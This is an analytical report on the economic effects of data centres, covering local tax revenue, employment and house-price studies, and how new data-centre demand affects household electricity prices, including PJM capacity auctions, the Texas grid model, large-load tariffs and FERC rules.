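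A host country can collect electricity tax even if a company moves its profit on paper or deducts its servers early, because the tax depends on where the company uses the power. But the company can still build its next data centre in another country, and Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water may lead companies to shop for the lowest rate, including abroad. Sweden still attracted some new investment, with Microsoft announcing a $3.2 billion expansion there in 2024, a year after the discount ended. However, one announcement doesn't show how many other projects went elsewhere, and Sweden still had cheap, low-carbon power to offer.

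English councils normally keep about half of the business rates they collect, an annual tax on commercial property, and the rest goes to central government. The United Kingdom has promised to let councils keep all of the growth in business rates in its AI growth zones, where the government speeds up planning and power connections for data centres. If a new site owes £20 million a year, the local share rises from about £10 million to £20 million, but the total collected nationally does not change. The policy gives residents a stronger financial reason to accept a project, which could increase national revenue indirectly if local refusals would otherwise have sent investment abroad. West Virginia moves revenue in the opposite direction, taking half of one part of a host area's property tax to reduce state income tax.

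### What would settle the net effect

Quarterly payments come with little detail, so forecasters cannot yet tell how much of the fall in corporate tax receipts comes from deductions for servers, deductions for research or the weaker minimum tax. Corporate tax returns would provide the most useful evidence. The government could publish totals for data-centre companies that separate postponed tax from permanent reductions, without revealing any one company's return.

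Researchers would then need to estimate how much building the tax law caused. Companies without taxable profit get no immediate benefit from expensing, so researchers could compare their spending with that of similar profitable companies. If spending rose as quickly in both groups after the 2025 law, the deduction probably had little effect. The comparison would have to allow for profitable companies' easier access to credit.

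A levelling-off in server purchases would also test whether companies have mostly postponed their tax. If they have, and the data centres earn what their owners expect, corporate tax receipts should then recover within about five years, as in the table. If receipts stay low, researchers could use companies' tax returns to tell whether permanent tax breaks, profits booked abroad or disappointing earnings were responsible.

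## Jobs, wages and house prices near data centres

People who support a local data centre mostly hope it will bring jobs. Economists' estimates of the jobs added in a typical host county range from too few to detect to several thousand. Much of the gap comes from what each study counts and which places it compares. The lower estimates are the better guide for a county considering a single site.

### Gross jobs and net jobs

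The largest estimates of data centres' economic contribution usually come from input-output models. An analyst traces data centres' spending to their suppliers using tables of trade between industries, then adds the jobs that data-centre and supplier workers support by spending their wages. The handout *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?* quotes the best-known result, JLARC's estimate that the industry contributes 74,000 jobs, $5.5 billion in labour income and $9.1 billion in GDP to Virginia.

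These are gross figures. Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that such a model assumes every job opening at a data centre becomes an extra job for the region. It counts a new job even when an electrician has only moved there from another project. The 74,000 figure is a reasonable guide to how much work in Virginia is connected with data centres, and so to how much is at risk if companies stop building. It does not show how many more people would have jobs if a county approved a project.

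To estimate how a data centre affects local employment, economists need to know what would have happened without it. Companies choose places that are already growing, so simply comparing counties with and without data centres is misleading. In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) found that private employment grew by 13.6% from 2003 to 2007 in counties that later got data centres, compared with 7.8% elsewhere. When they compared employment changes in host counties with those in other counties, they estimated that data centres raised employment by about 15%. The estimate fell to about 4% when they matched each host with counties whose employment had followed a similar path.

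### Cancelled projects as a comparison

Bahar and Wright have since changed their method and most of their conclusions. In their revised summary, published by Brookings, they compare places that received their first large data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. Both groups had the land, power and fibre to attract a developer, so they should be more alike than places with data centres and the average county.

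| | First version, May 2026 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in the sample | About 770 | About 1,500 |
| Comparison | Counties with similar earlier employment growth | Places with cancelled projects, 52 in all |
| Employment | All private jobs up 4–5% | Data processing up 56%, telecommunications up 43% |
| Wages | Up about 3% | Unchanged |
| House prices | No significant change | Up 2–5% |
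| Extra jobs in a typical host county | About 4,400 | 100–200 |

The two job totals are not strictly comparable, because the revised one appears to cover only data processing and telecommunications. But the revised summary no longer includes an estimate for total employment, and the original estimate was already weak. Bahar and Wright had tested it by assigning false opening dates to 300 counties without a large data centre. Six years after the false date, 63% of those counties differed from their matched counties by at least as much as the average real host county did. The test is hard to pass, because single counties vary more than an average of 90 counties, and Bahar and Wright called the test inconclusive.

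A 56% rise in data-processing employment can mean only a small number of jobs. A county with 200 such workers would gain 112. In *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), Bahar and Wright attribute the industry's growth to the operator's on-site staff. A hyperscale campus typically employs 50 to 200 of them, so they may account for most of the 100 to 200 extra jobs. The rise in telecommunications employment extends beyond the operator's staff, but it appears only in counties with hyperscale sites. Hyperscale sites need high-capacity fibre connections and network operations centres, whereas tenants of a colocation building may have no staff nearby.

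The new comparison relies on only 52 projects, and companies do not cancel at random. If a company withdrew because the utility could not supply enough power, the same shortage may have held back other employers there. The places that got data centres would then look better largely because they had enough power.

### Growth along the fibre network

Alvarez and colleagues study how a county changes as its whole data-centre industry grows, rather than after the first opening. They measure the industry by its cumulative revenue in the county since 1995, on a logarithmic scale. In a county that already has data centres, a one-unit increase means that cumulative revenue becomes about 2.7 times as large. Only 7.6% of counties had data centres by 2020, and the average increase among them was about 2.5 units.

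To account for companies choosing to build in growing places, they use two instruments, which are variables that help predict where data centres grow but should not affect the local economy in any other way. One multiplies a county's closeness to a long-haul fibre node by the growth of data-centre revenue in China. The other multiplies the county's 1980 share of the country's urban college population by data-centre revenue growth in the rest of the world outside the United States. The reasoning is that no single American county influences worldwide demand for computing, but this demand leads to more building in places that were already suitable for historical reasons.

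In the May 2026 version, each unit of growth raised a county's total employment by 3.9% and its data-processing employment by roughly 29% between 1995 and 2020. The effect on construction jobs was more than eight times as large in the decade to 2005 as over the full 25 years. Total wages reported on tax returns rose by 5.9%, but so did the number of returns, which suggests the county had more earners rather than better-paid ones.

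The house-price coefficient of 0.177 means that each unit added 17.7 percentage points to price growth since 1995. Prices in the average county rose by 109% over that period. If a house-price index would otherwise have risen from 100 to 209, one unit would take it to about 227, making homes roughly 8% more expensive in 2020.

Some of these effects shrink when the estimates include state fixed effects, which limit the comparison to counties in the same state. The employment effect falls to 2.6% and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects on construction jobs and electricity prices almost vanish. Data-processing employment, the number of business establishments and house prices still rise.

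The instruments do not clearly separate the effect of data centres from other causes of growth. Worldwide growth over a given period is the same for every county, so the instruments differ between counties only because of fibre and the 1980 college population. Many other things could have made college cities grow, and their housing more expensive, since 1995. Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced both measures with two others: whether the terrain made long-distance routes cheap to build, and where data centres could historically connect to the fibre network. They report that the new instrument does not systematically predict how counties fared before the modern expansion of data centres. Employment and house prices still rise in the new version, so those findings do not depend on the college measure, but the coefficients above come from the older version.

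### First openings in cities and rural counties

The economists Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng compared counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none. They report in *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers* that employment rose by about 0.9% in the first three years and by roughly 3.5% in the longer term. Wages rose by 1.1% at first and about 5% later, and building permits rose by 16.1%.

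Metropolitan counties received nearly all of these gains. Their employment rose by about 4.1%, while the effect on jobs and wages in less populous counties was negligible, though Yue and Zeng did find a small fall in rural unemployment. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* explains that rural sites often employ fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in many specialised services from outside the county. Cities already have the contractors and suppliers.

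It is hard to believe that one building could produce the metropolitan estimate. In Bahar and Wright's first sample, the median county with only colocation sites had about 366,000 private jobs, and 4.1% of that is about 15,000. Research they cite suggests that each high-tech job supports about 2.5 others nearby, so a data centre with 200 staff would account for perhaps 700 jobs in total. The rest would have to come from later data centres or from growth the city would have had anyway. Yue and Zeng did find larger gains in counties that attracted several data centres within five years.

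The first version of Bahar and Wright also found the opposite geographic pattern, with employment up 5.6% in the smaller half of host counties and 3.3% in the larger half. "Smaller" is relative to other host counties, so that half may include suburbs that Yue and Zeng count as metropolitan. Still, the rural result is less certain than confident public statements about it suggest.

### Texas

Hicks, Boyce and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, followed all 254 Texas counties from 2000 to 2024 and found negligible long-term gains. Construction employment grew faster for a short time, but neither large nor small data centres attracted a cluster of technology companies. The researchers suggest this is because a company can train AI models far from its customers and engineers.

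In Hicks's preliminary estimates for Texas, each opening came with about 195 extra jobs in non-residential building, the only clear effect. Each also came with 153 extra jobs in data processing, but that estimate was so uncertain that Hicks treats it as zero. Yet 153 is in the middle of Bahar and Wright's revised range of 100 to 200. In a county with 366,000 jobs, 153 more is a rise of 0.04%, which hardly any statistical method could detect. The Texas results are therefore good evidence against a gain of thousands of jobs, but weak evidence against a gain of one or two hundred.

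Hicks also suspects that some of the growth in data-processing employment is only reclassification. Since 2010, American employment in data processing has risen by 256,000 while employment at wired telecommunications carriers has fallen by 294,000, and some people may be doing much the same work under a new industry code. Reclassification would not easily explain Bahar and Wright's revised results, in which host counties also gained telecommunications jobs.

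### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | Comparison | Employment | Wages | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings (Bahar and Wright, revised) | Places with cancelled projects | 100–200 jobs in a typical host county | No change | Up 2–5% |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Counties less suited to data centres by fibre and college population | Up 3.9% per unit of growth | Total wages up 5.9% per unit | Up roughly 8% per unit |
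| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without a data centre | Up 0.9% in three years, about 3.5% later | Up about 5% in the longer term | – |
| Hicks and colleagues | Other Texas counties | No lasting gain | – | – |

The choice of comparison probably affects the estimates most. Bahar and Wright's estimate shrank each time they compared places that host data centres with more similar places. Good matches are scarce because data centres are concentrated in few places. Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing?* (2026) reports that 92% of American counties have none and 1% have ten or more. A national average therefore depends on a few hundred unusual places.

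The studies also differ in how much construction they measure. A study of a county's first data-centre opening also picks up the effects of any that opened later. In Bahar and Wright's first sample, about half the host counties went on to have more than one large data centre, and the average was nearly five. Alvarez and colleagues include the later sites on purpose. Neither approach estimates the effect of a single building, although a county board usually has to vote on just one.

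Counting jobs per megawatt is a rougher way to adjust for size. *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* (Corbett, 2026) describes an MIT Center for Real Estate study of 1,584 data centres that opened between 2000 and 2023. After three to five years, local employment was higher by about 2.74 jobs per megawatt, mostly in warehousing, transport and professional services, with little change in shops and restaurants. At that rate, a 100 MW site would bring about 274 jobs. Scaling this up to 2,740 jobs for a 1 GW campus would be unwise, because most of the buildings in the sample were far smaller and larger sites need fewer staff per megawatt.

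These studies mostly describe data centres from before the AI boom. The data in Alvarez and colleagues' May results end in 2020, and the other studies' data end by 2024. According to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*, the typical large data centre in 2026 has 32 homes per square mile around it, compared with 116 in 2017, and those due in 2027 are a median of 34 miles from a major city centre. The areas hosting new data centres also tend to be poorer. If Yue and Zeng are right about rural counties, past averages overstate what these places will gain. But the new campuses are much larger than the old ones, so they will need more staff and several more years of building work.

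### Construction and permanent work

Construction brings far more workers to a site than operation does, but only for a few years. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid write that construction jobs usually come early, while operating jobs are fewer but last longer. A caption in Site Selection magazine's excerpt from Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets* gives the number of construction and operating jobs at Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska. Louisiana officials gave both figures for Meta's Hyperion campus when they announced it in December 2024.

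| Project | Investment | Construction jobs at peak | Permanent jobs | Permanent jobs per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Sarpy County, Nebraska | $2.5 billion | 1,300 | 300 | 120 |
| Meta, Hyperion, Louisiana (as announced) | $10 billion | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Typical hyperscale campus, from Bahar and Wright | $0.5–2 billion | – | 50–200 | About 100 |

The Sarpy and Hyperion figures come from the company and the state, and Hyperion's are promises. The ratio of jobs to investment is likely to keep falling, because AI chips make a site much more expensive without requiring many more people to run it.

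Peak headcounts overstate the amount of construction work. If the Sarpy project employed an average of 800 people for four years, it provided 3,200 person-years of work, while its 300 permanent jobs would provide 6,000 over 20 years. Many of the builders may live elsewhere, especially if the site is rural, and spend most of their pay there.

Construction can last much longer in a large cluster because one project follows another. According to the handout on Virginia, data centres make up a third to a half of construction companies' current projects there and nearly two-thirds of their backlog. Electrical workers say the demand has expanded their apprenticeship programme from 300 places to 500. Apprentices learn a trade they can use elsewhere, but a region that trains its workforce for data centres will have many electricians looking for work if building stops.

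### House prices across the county and next to the site

The county-wide studies find that house prices rise, while the best evidence on the immediate neighbourhood shows that they fall, and both can be true. *Data Centers Lower Nearby Housing Values* (Schlauch and Greenhill, 2026) compares sales near newly announced large data centres with sales in similar areas near sites announced later. In the five years after an announcement, prices fell by an average of 3% within three miles and 7.2% within one mile, or about $29,000 on a $400,000 house. The falls were larger near hyperscale sites.

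Liu's Princeton thesis on Virginia and Texas, *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (2026), found smaller effects. Home prices within 1.5 miles of a data centre did not change on average, though they fell by 1.3% to 1.8% near mid-size and large facilities. Liu compared these homes with others five to ten miles away. If a data centre raised prices across the whole county by 3%, a house that lost 1.5% relative to those more distant homes would still be worth more than before. Schlauch and Greenhill used other data-centre areas for comparison, so their estimate comes closer to the owner's total loss.

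George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in Northern Virginia, where homes sold for more the closer they were to a data centre. This is only a correlation, and the researchers suggest it arises partly because data centres there cluster near airports, main roads and jobs, which buyers also want to be near.

Lower property tax may be one reason that prices rise elsewhere in the county. In Loudoun County, the saving on a $700,000 house is $1,400 a year on a cautious estimate. A buyer who discounts future savings at 5% a year would pay up to $28,000 more for the house, or 4% of its price, which is within Bahar and Wright's range of 2–5%. If this is the main cause, the higher price and the lower tax are the same benefit, and supporters who add them together count it twice. A new buyer gets the lower tax but pays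 for it through the higher price.

Owners who live well away from the site gain mainly when they sell or borrow against the house. Those who stay may just get a higher tax bill if the county does not lower its rate. Renters and first-time buyers are worse off if housing costs rise with prices, since wages do not rise in Bahar and Wright's revised results. A family buying a $300,000 house would pay $6,000 to $15,000 more. Liu found that rents fell next to large sites, so tenants there may pay less, but their homes have also become less pleasant.

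Schlauch and Greenhill found that before 2021, house prices near a data centre fell mainly when it began operating. Near more recently announced sites, almost all of the fall comes at the announcement, so owners next to a site cannot easily avoid the loss by selling before the data centre opens.

A county could often afford to compensate these owners. At 32 homes per square mile, about 900 homes lie within three miles of a rural site. If each is worth $300,000 and loses 3%, the total loss is about $8 million. The $10 billion project planned in Berkeley County, West Virginia, would pay nearly eight times that in property tax every year. Losses would be much larger in a dense suburb. Schlauch and Greenhill estimate the national total at $20.6 billion.

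### Data that would settle the dispute

Economists mostly have to infer a data centre's workforce from county totals. Companies that receive tax exemptions often have to report job numbers to the state, so states could publish each site's headcount, including contractors, along with its opening date, capacity and cost. Economists could then use payroll records linked to home addresses to see whether the workers already lived in the county and whether they had left another local job.

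Researchers also need a better record of cancelled projects, with the reason for each. The most useful are those that a company dropped because its own plans changed, since these cancellations don't reflect the local economy. If the competing teams applied their methods to the same list of sites and reported jobs per 100 MW, they could find out how much of their disagreement comes from method and how much from the sample. Bahar and Wright have promised to publish their data and code, which would be a start. The large AI campuses will take longer to assess, because those that open in 2026 will not have six years of employment records until 2032.

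## Whether data centres raise other customers' electricity bills

A data centre pays most of its local tax to its host county, but it can change electricity prices for people several states away. The main national study finds that data centres slightly lowered household prices between 2015 and 2024. In the PJM region, where power supply has become scarce, they have very probably raised prices since 2025. Both can be true because new demand spreads a utility's fixed costs over more sales but can also raise the market price of power.

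### How a bill is built

A household's electricity bill has three main parts. The energy charge covers the electricity used. The capacity charge pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, even if they seldom run. The wires charge covers long-distance transmission lines and the local distribution network. Fuel costs vary with use, but many other costs are fixed. A power line, for example, costs much the same however much electricity it carries.

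Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh), so it charges an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then adds 2 TWh of demand. The average price falls if serving the data centre costs less than $200 million a year, and rises if it costs more.

Large customers usually pay a lower rate than households, partly because they are cheaper to serve. The last column of the table is based on an assumed rate of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, at which the data centre would pay $160 million a year.

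| Yearly cost of serving the data centre | Average price | Price for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9.2 cents | 9.4 cents |
| $180 million | 9.8 cents | 10.2 cents |
| $200 million | 10.0 cents | 10.4 cents |
| $300 million | 10.8 cents | 11.4 cents |

If the data centre pays $180 million, the average price falls, but other customers pay more because that is $20 million less than the data centre costs to serve. A utility can therefore truthfully say that a project lowered its average price even though it raised other customers' bills.

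In a wholesale market, new demand also changes the price of the power that existing customers use. Every plant running in a given hour receives roughly the same price, which depends on the most expensive plant needed. Suppose the utility in the example spent $400 million of its $1 billion on market energy at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the data centre raises the market price to 5 cents, the utility's average price stays at 10 cents. At a market price of 6 cents, the average rises to 11 cents, and much of the extra money goes to owners of plants that were already running. A utility that owns its plants avoids most of this effect, because regulators let it charge what the plants cost plus a return.

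### Household prices up to 2024

Watten and colleagues studied household electricity prices in 48 states from 2015 to 2024. They estimate that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered prices by about 0.4%.

Companies prefer to build where power is cheap, so low prices may attract data centres rather than result from them. To separate these two effects, the researchers used the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947 as an instrument, because data centres need fibre-optic cables, which often follow highways. They also controlled for population and economic output, which highways also affect.

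The highway plan only weakly predicts where data centres grew. Its F-statistic, a measure of predictive strength, is 7.8, below the customary minimum of 10. A test designed for such weak instruments still rules out a price increase, but puts the fall anywhere from 1.4% to 12.1% for what the researchers describe as a doubling of capacity. Watten and colleagues say that growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's price by 6%, but they base that figure on their estimate for the whole decade. Their estimate for 2019–24 alone is half as large and implies a fall of just under 3%.

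A more serious problem is that the 1947 plan never changes, so the researchers cannot use it to compare a state with itself over time. They instead compare states within a region. If states with more highways have cheaper power for some other reason, this method will wrongly attribute the lower prices to data centres. Texas, California, Florida and New York each form a region of their own, so they contribute almost nothing to the estimate. When the researchers compared each state with itself, without the instrument, they found an effect less than a tenth as large as the main estimate. They found no effect in year-to-year changes.

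Together, these results are good evidence that data centres did not raise household electricity prices much before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered those prices. The lead author, Asa Watten, works for the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities, and utilities profit from serving new demand. Independent researchers should therefore repeat the study, though the simpler comparisons also show no increase.

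Price changes in individual states fit the main finding. Household electricity prices in Virginia, which has many data centres, rose at close to the average rate. California added few data centres for its size, but prices there rose by nearly 40% from 2021 to 2024, largely because of wildfire costs.

In the May version of their county study, Alvarez and colleagues instead found that each unit of data-centre growth raised the electricity price by 0.009, which they treat as about 0.9%. The true figure may be larger, because their numbers appear to be in dollars per kilowatt-hour rather than percentages. The average price change in their data over 25 years is 0.038, which is close to the national rise of about $0.037 per kilowatt-hour but far below the national percentage rise of more than 50%. If so, each unit added about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

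The estimate falls to 0.001, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the researchers compare counties only within the same state. The original result may therefore reflect other differences between states. But a utility usually charges the same rates throughout its territory. If a data centre raised prices across a whole state, comparing that state's counties would miss most of the increase.

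Watten and colleagues face a similar problem with price increases that neighbouring states share. They tested whether data centres affected prices across state borders, but the highway plan was almost useless for this test, with an F-statistic below 1. Their study is therefore poorly suited to detecting price effects in a market that covers many states.

### A model of Texas in 2030

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what could happen if Texas had 38.9 GW of data centres by 2030. It places 371 existing and planned projects on a map of the state's grid, then calculates the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines to serve them.

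In the main case, which used 2023 weather, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $16.40 more a month. About 68% of the increase came from the wholesale price, which rose from 2.6 to 3.8 cents. The rest came from $32 billion of investment in transmission.

| Case | Increase in household cost per kilowatt-hour |
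|---|---|
| Main case | 1.64 cents |
| Weather of each year from 2019 to 2023 | 1.28–2.26 cents |
| Companies can build gas plants beside data centres | 0.92 cents |
| Data centres pay no share of new transmission costs | 1.87 cents |

The location of power plants matters more in this model than the rule for sharing transmission costs. But the cheaper case puts gas plants at 44 of the 51 places where data centres connect to the grid. That would add to the air pollution and noise that neighbours already object to.

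Zhou and colleagues say their results are not a forecast. The model assumes that companies build every project and that all the power comes through the grid. Cancelling some projects would reduce the increase by a smaller share than it reduced demand, since a quarter of the demand added 0.67 cents through the wholesale price, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it.

The 1.64-cent increase also leaves out a benefit to households. Under the model's rules, data centres pay about 30% of the cost of new transmission, and the same rules would make them share the cost of existing lines. If a household now pays 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for those lines, its charge would fall by about 0.3 cents, offsetting nearly a fifth of the increase. But the main case also excludes some very high prices during shortages. When the researchers modelled Texas's shortage-pricing rule, the wholesale increase alone was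 between 2.3 and 2.9 cents in four of the five weather years.

### How PJM's auction passes on the cost

PJM buys capacity at auction for each June-to-May year, long before it knows how much power customers will use. Utilities forecast their demand and add the large customers they expect. PJM then adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather to decide how much capacity the region needs. The American Public Power Association notes that large data centres have continued to increase this requirement.

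Power plant owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM generally accepts the cheapest offers first. It pays all the owners whose offers it accepts in an area the same price, including those who would have taken less. Utilities and retailers pass the cost on to their customers, largely according to how much electricity each group uses when demand peaks.

A small increase in demand can therefore be very expensive. Suppose PJM needs 130,000 MW of capacity and the price is $100 per megawatt a day, which comes to $4.7 billion a year. New data centres then add 5,000 MW and push the price to $325. The total rises to $16 billion, but the data centres pay only $0.6 billion of it. Existing customers pay $10.7 billion more for the same amount of capacity.

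The actual price has risen even more. It was $28.92 in most of the region for the year ending in May 2025. The July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, cleared at the maximum of $325, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. A household that accounts for 3 kW of peak demand, and whose supplier buys all its capacity in the auction, would pay about $30 a month at that price, compared with less than $3 at the old one. Even at $325, PJM bought 6,831 MW less than it needed to meet its reliability standard.

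Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor for PJM, estimates that data centres accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, or 46%. They accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the July auction, BTW Media reports. Such figures measure the difference between the actual cost and the cost if the forecast had included no data centres. For the 2026–27 auction, the monitor found that existing and expected data centres raised the total by $7.3 billion, or 82%.

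Households share the $29.4 billion with data centres and other businesses. PJM points out that auction totals overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers own power plants or have separate contracts. The four auctions cover June 2025 to May 2029, so more than half the charges had yet to reach bills by December 2026, and stopping construction now would not cancel them.

A price cap has kept the total down. The monitor estimates that the cap saved $13.1 billion over two auctions, according to Utility Dive. Without it, the cost attributed to data centres would probably have been higher too.

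Capacity is only one part of wholesale costs. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that total wholesale costs had reached $56.7 billion so far in 2026, up 46% from a year earlier. Data centres' 9% share is about $5 billion, while the total rose by about $18 billion. If the 9% covers everything that data centres added, other causes account for most of the increase.

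### Whether PJM's model is at fault

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data-centre industries, blames PJM more than data centres. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe how the firm rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They argue that PJM underestimates the capacity of existing plants by about 4 GW because it leaves out the extra power that gas turbines produce in cold air and the improvements made to plants since a severe winter storm in 2022.

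They calculate that better modelling would have saved customers $6.7 billion in 2025–26, with PJM buying only 14 MW less capacity, and another $4.9 billion in 2026–27, with PJM buying 800 MW less. A small change in quantity can save this much because the resulting change in price applies to every plant in the auction.

This explanation is compatible with the monitor's. The price jumped because demand was high compared with the supply PJM counted, so it would have been lower if there had been less demand or if PJM had counted more supply. For 2026–27, the monitor attributes $7.3 billion to data centres and SemiAnalysis attributes $4.9 billion to PJM's model. Adding these figures would count some of the money twice.

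SemiAnalysis's recalculation finds 3.8 GW of additional supply, which would fill only 56% of the shortfall in the July auction, so better modelling alone would not have closed the gap. Outsiders cannot easily check the recalculation because only paying clients can see the full rebuilt model. PJM also has reason to be cautious, since counting on plants that fail in a winter storm could cause blackouts.

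Boswall and colleagues make a stronger case against the design of the auction. PJM pays old plants the same price as new ones, although the old plants are already built. Its contracts last only one year, which gives little security to a company deciding whether to build a plant that will run for decades. A separate auction with long contracts for new plants could attract supply without raising what customers pay for the old ones. PJM would still have to pay the old plants enough to keep them open.

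### Forecasts and the December 2026 auction

Customers can end up paying for data centres that are never built, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, reports in its release *OPC asks PJM Board to intervene to protect customers* that utilities' submissions for the 2026 forecast roughly doubled the expected growth in data-centre demand by 2030, to about 60 GW.

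After the July auction, PJM planned a separate "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 MW to cover the shortfall. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports that PJM might now buy as little as 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. If the July auction had used the lower forecasts, its price might well have been below the cap.

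The backstop plan would give new power plants contracts running as late as 2043. PJM intended new large customers to pay for these contracts, but in August Boswall and colleagues found that no state had yet passed the rules needed to charge those customers. PJM said the plan depended on states protecting other customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In September, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

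PJM also planned a regular auction in December 2026 for the year starting in June 2029. It proposed to exclude new large customers' demand from that auction unless they brought their own capacity. The monitor has long wanted new data centres to bring their own generation. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor says this would largely protect other customers from uncertain forecasts, but not from the effect of existing data centres.

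In August, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked PJM to prevent excessive prices in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). It noted that stricter checks on data-centre forecasts had begun but would not normally finish until February. PJM (2026) replied that its proposal would remove projects unlikely to open in time anyway, because they would not claim to be bringing capacity.

State consumer advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to postpone its base capacity auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast, Howland (2026) reported on 19 November in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. They warned that holding the auction sooner could add billions of dollars in unnecessary costs. This is plausible, because the auction has a price floor of $175 as well as the $325 cap, according to *PJM Reforms In Progress* (2026). For the amount of capacity PJM bought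 in July, the difference between the floor and the cap is $7.6 billion a year. However, a delay would give companies less time to build plants before June 2029.

### What large-load tariffs can and cannot do

A large-load tariff may require a deposit or an exit fee as well as a minimum payment and a long contract. Watten and colleagues say Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long contracts.

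Suppose a utility builds lines and substations for a data centre that cost $60 million a year. If the data centre pays only for the power it uses, and uses half as much as planned, it might cover $30 million and leave other customers to pay the remaining $30 million. If it had to pay at least 85% of the planned amount, it would cover $51 million even if it used no power.

Ohio's utility commission approved terms like these in 2025 for new data centres above 25 MW in AEP Ohio's territory. For up to 12 years, these data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they request. AEP Ohio's queue of data-centre requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. The tariff probably discouraged some serious projects, but many of the requests were evidently speculative. A minimum payment can therefore improve forecasts as well as protect other customers when a forecast is wrong.

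The contract protects other customers only while it lasts. Twelve years of payments will not cover the cost of a line that the utility expects to use for 40 years, so other customers could have to pay the rest if the data centre closes. Even a long contract gives little protection if the company that signed it goes bankrupt, which is why consumer advocates ask for collateral. *PJM staff’s proposed plan for addressing data centers detrimental to residential customers*, from the Maryland Office of People’s Counsel, calls for binding commitments to pay before PJM buys power-plant capacity for a data centre.

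A tariff also does little about market prices. A data centre can pay for its own substation and every megawatt it reserves, yet raise the price other customers pay for capacity. To prevent that, it would have to add new supply or use less power when supply is short. In the Texas model, most of the increase comes through the wholesale price, so a tariff that covered only transmission and distribution costs would not prevent most of it.

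### Federal orders and transmission costs

FERC regulates wholesale markets and interstate transmission, while states regulate the rates that homes and businesses pay. A large data centre involves both, because it is a retail customer that can require new transmission lines.

A data centre usually pays for the equipment that connects its site to the grid. It is harder to decide who should pay to strengthen the wider network. If a data centre needs a line that costs $100 million a year, the grid operator can charge it the whole amount or share the cost among everyone who uses the network. Charging the data centre the whole amount is too much if the line also makes other customers' supply more reliable, but sharing the cost makes distant households pay for a line that nobody would have built without the data centre.

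In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked FERC to set rules for connecting customers above 20 MW to the transmission network, and proposed that these customers pay the full cost of the upgrades they need. State regulators objected that connecting retail customers was their responsibility. In June 2026 FERC ordered grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones, so the effect on other customers' bills may differ between regions.

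FERC has separately dealt with co-location, in which a data centre takes power from a plant next door. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clearer rules, and in April 2026 it sent PJM's proposal back for more work, according to Energy Central. Developers argue that a co-located data centre uses the network less and should pay less for it. That is reasonable if the data centre can shut down when its plant fails, but if it relies on the grid at those times, the utility still has to keep lines and plants ready. Taking power from an existing plant, rather than a new one, also leaves less for everyone else.

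Each customer's share of network costs also depends on how operators measure network use. Texas divides transmission costs according to each customer's demand at four summer peaks. A data centre that switches to its own generators then can avoid much of the charge, even though it uses the network the rest of the year. A 2025 Texas law requires a review of this method. The 1.87-cent case in the Texas model shows the most that households would pay if data centres paid none of their share of new transmission costs.

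Even a clear federal rule would normally leave state commissions to decide how to split a utility's share between data centres and households.

### Why prices could fall before and rise now

Until recently, most of the country had spare power plants, and demand had hardly grown for years. New data centres could use existing equipment more fully, spreading its cost over more sales. Watten and colleagues expect this to lower average prices wherever the cost of supplying one more kilowatt-hour is below the average price. They warn that shortages could reverse the effect, and point to a backlog of orders for gas turbines, scarce transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar farms.

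More expensive power plants do not fully explain PJM's price increases, however. Watten and colleagues estimate the fixed cost of a new gas plant at less than 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, even after a 60% rise in construction costs. If energy adds about 4 cents, supplying a data centre still costs less than the average retail price in most places. A utility that could build the plant quickly and charge only for its cost might therefore lower its average price.

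Companies cannot build power plants quickly enough in PJM, so existing customers pay the shortage price on all the capacity they buy in its market. The increase comes mainly from that higher price, not from the cost of building for data centres. Households whose utilities own their plants are better protected from it, which may be one reason that prices in Virginia did not rise faster than average. But their utilities may build plants for data centres that never open and then charge households for those plants.

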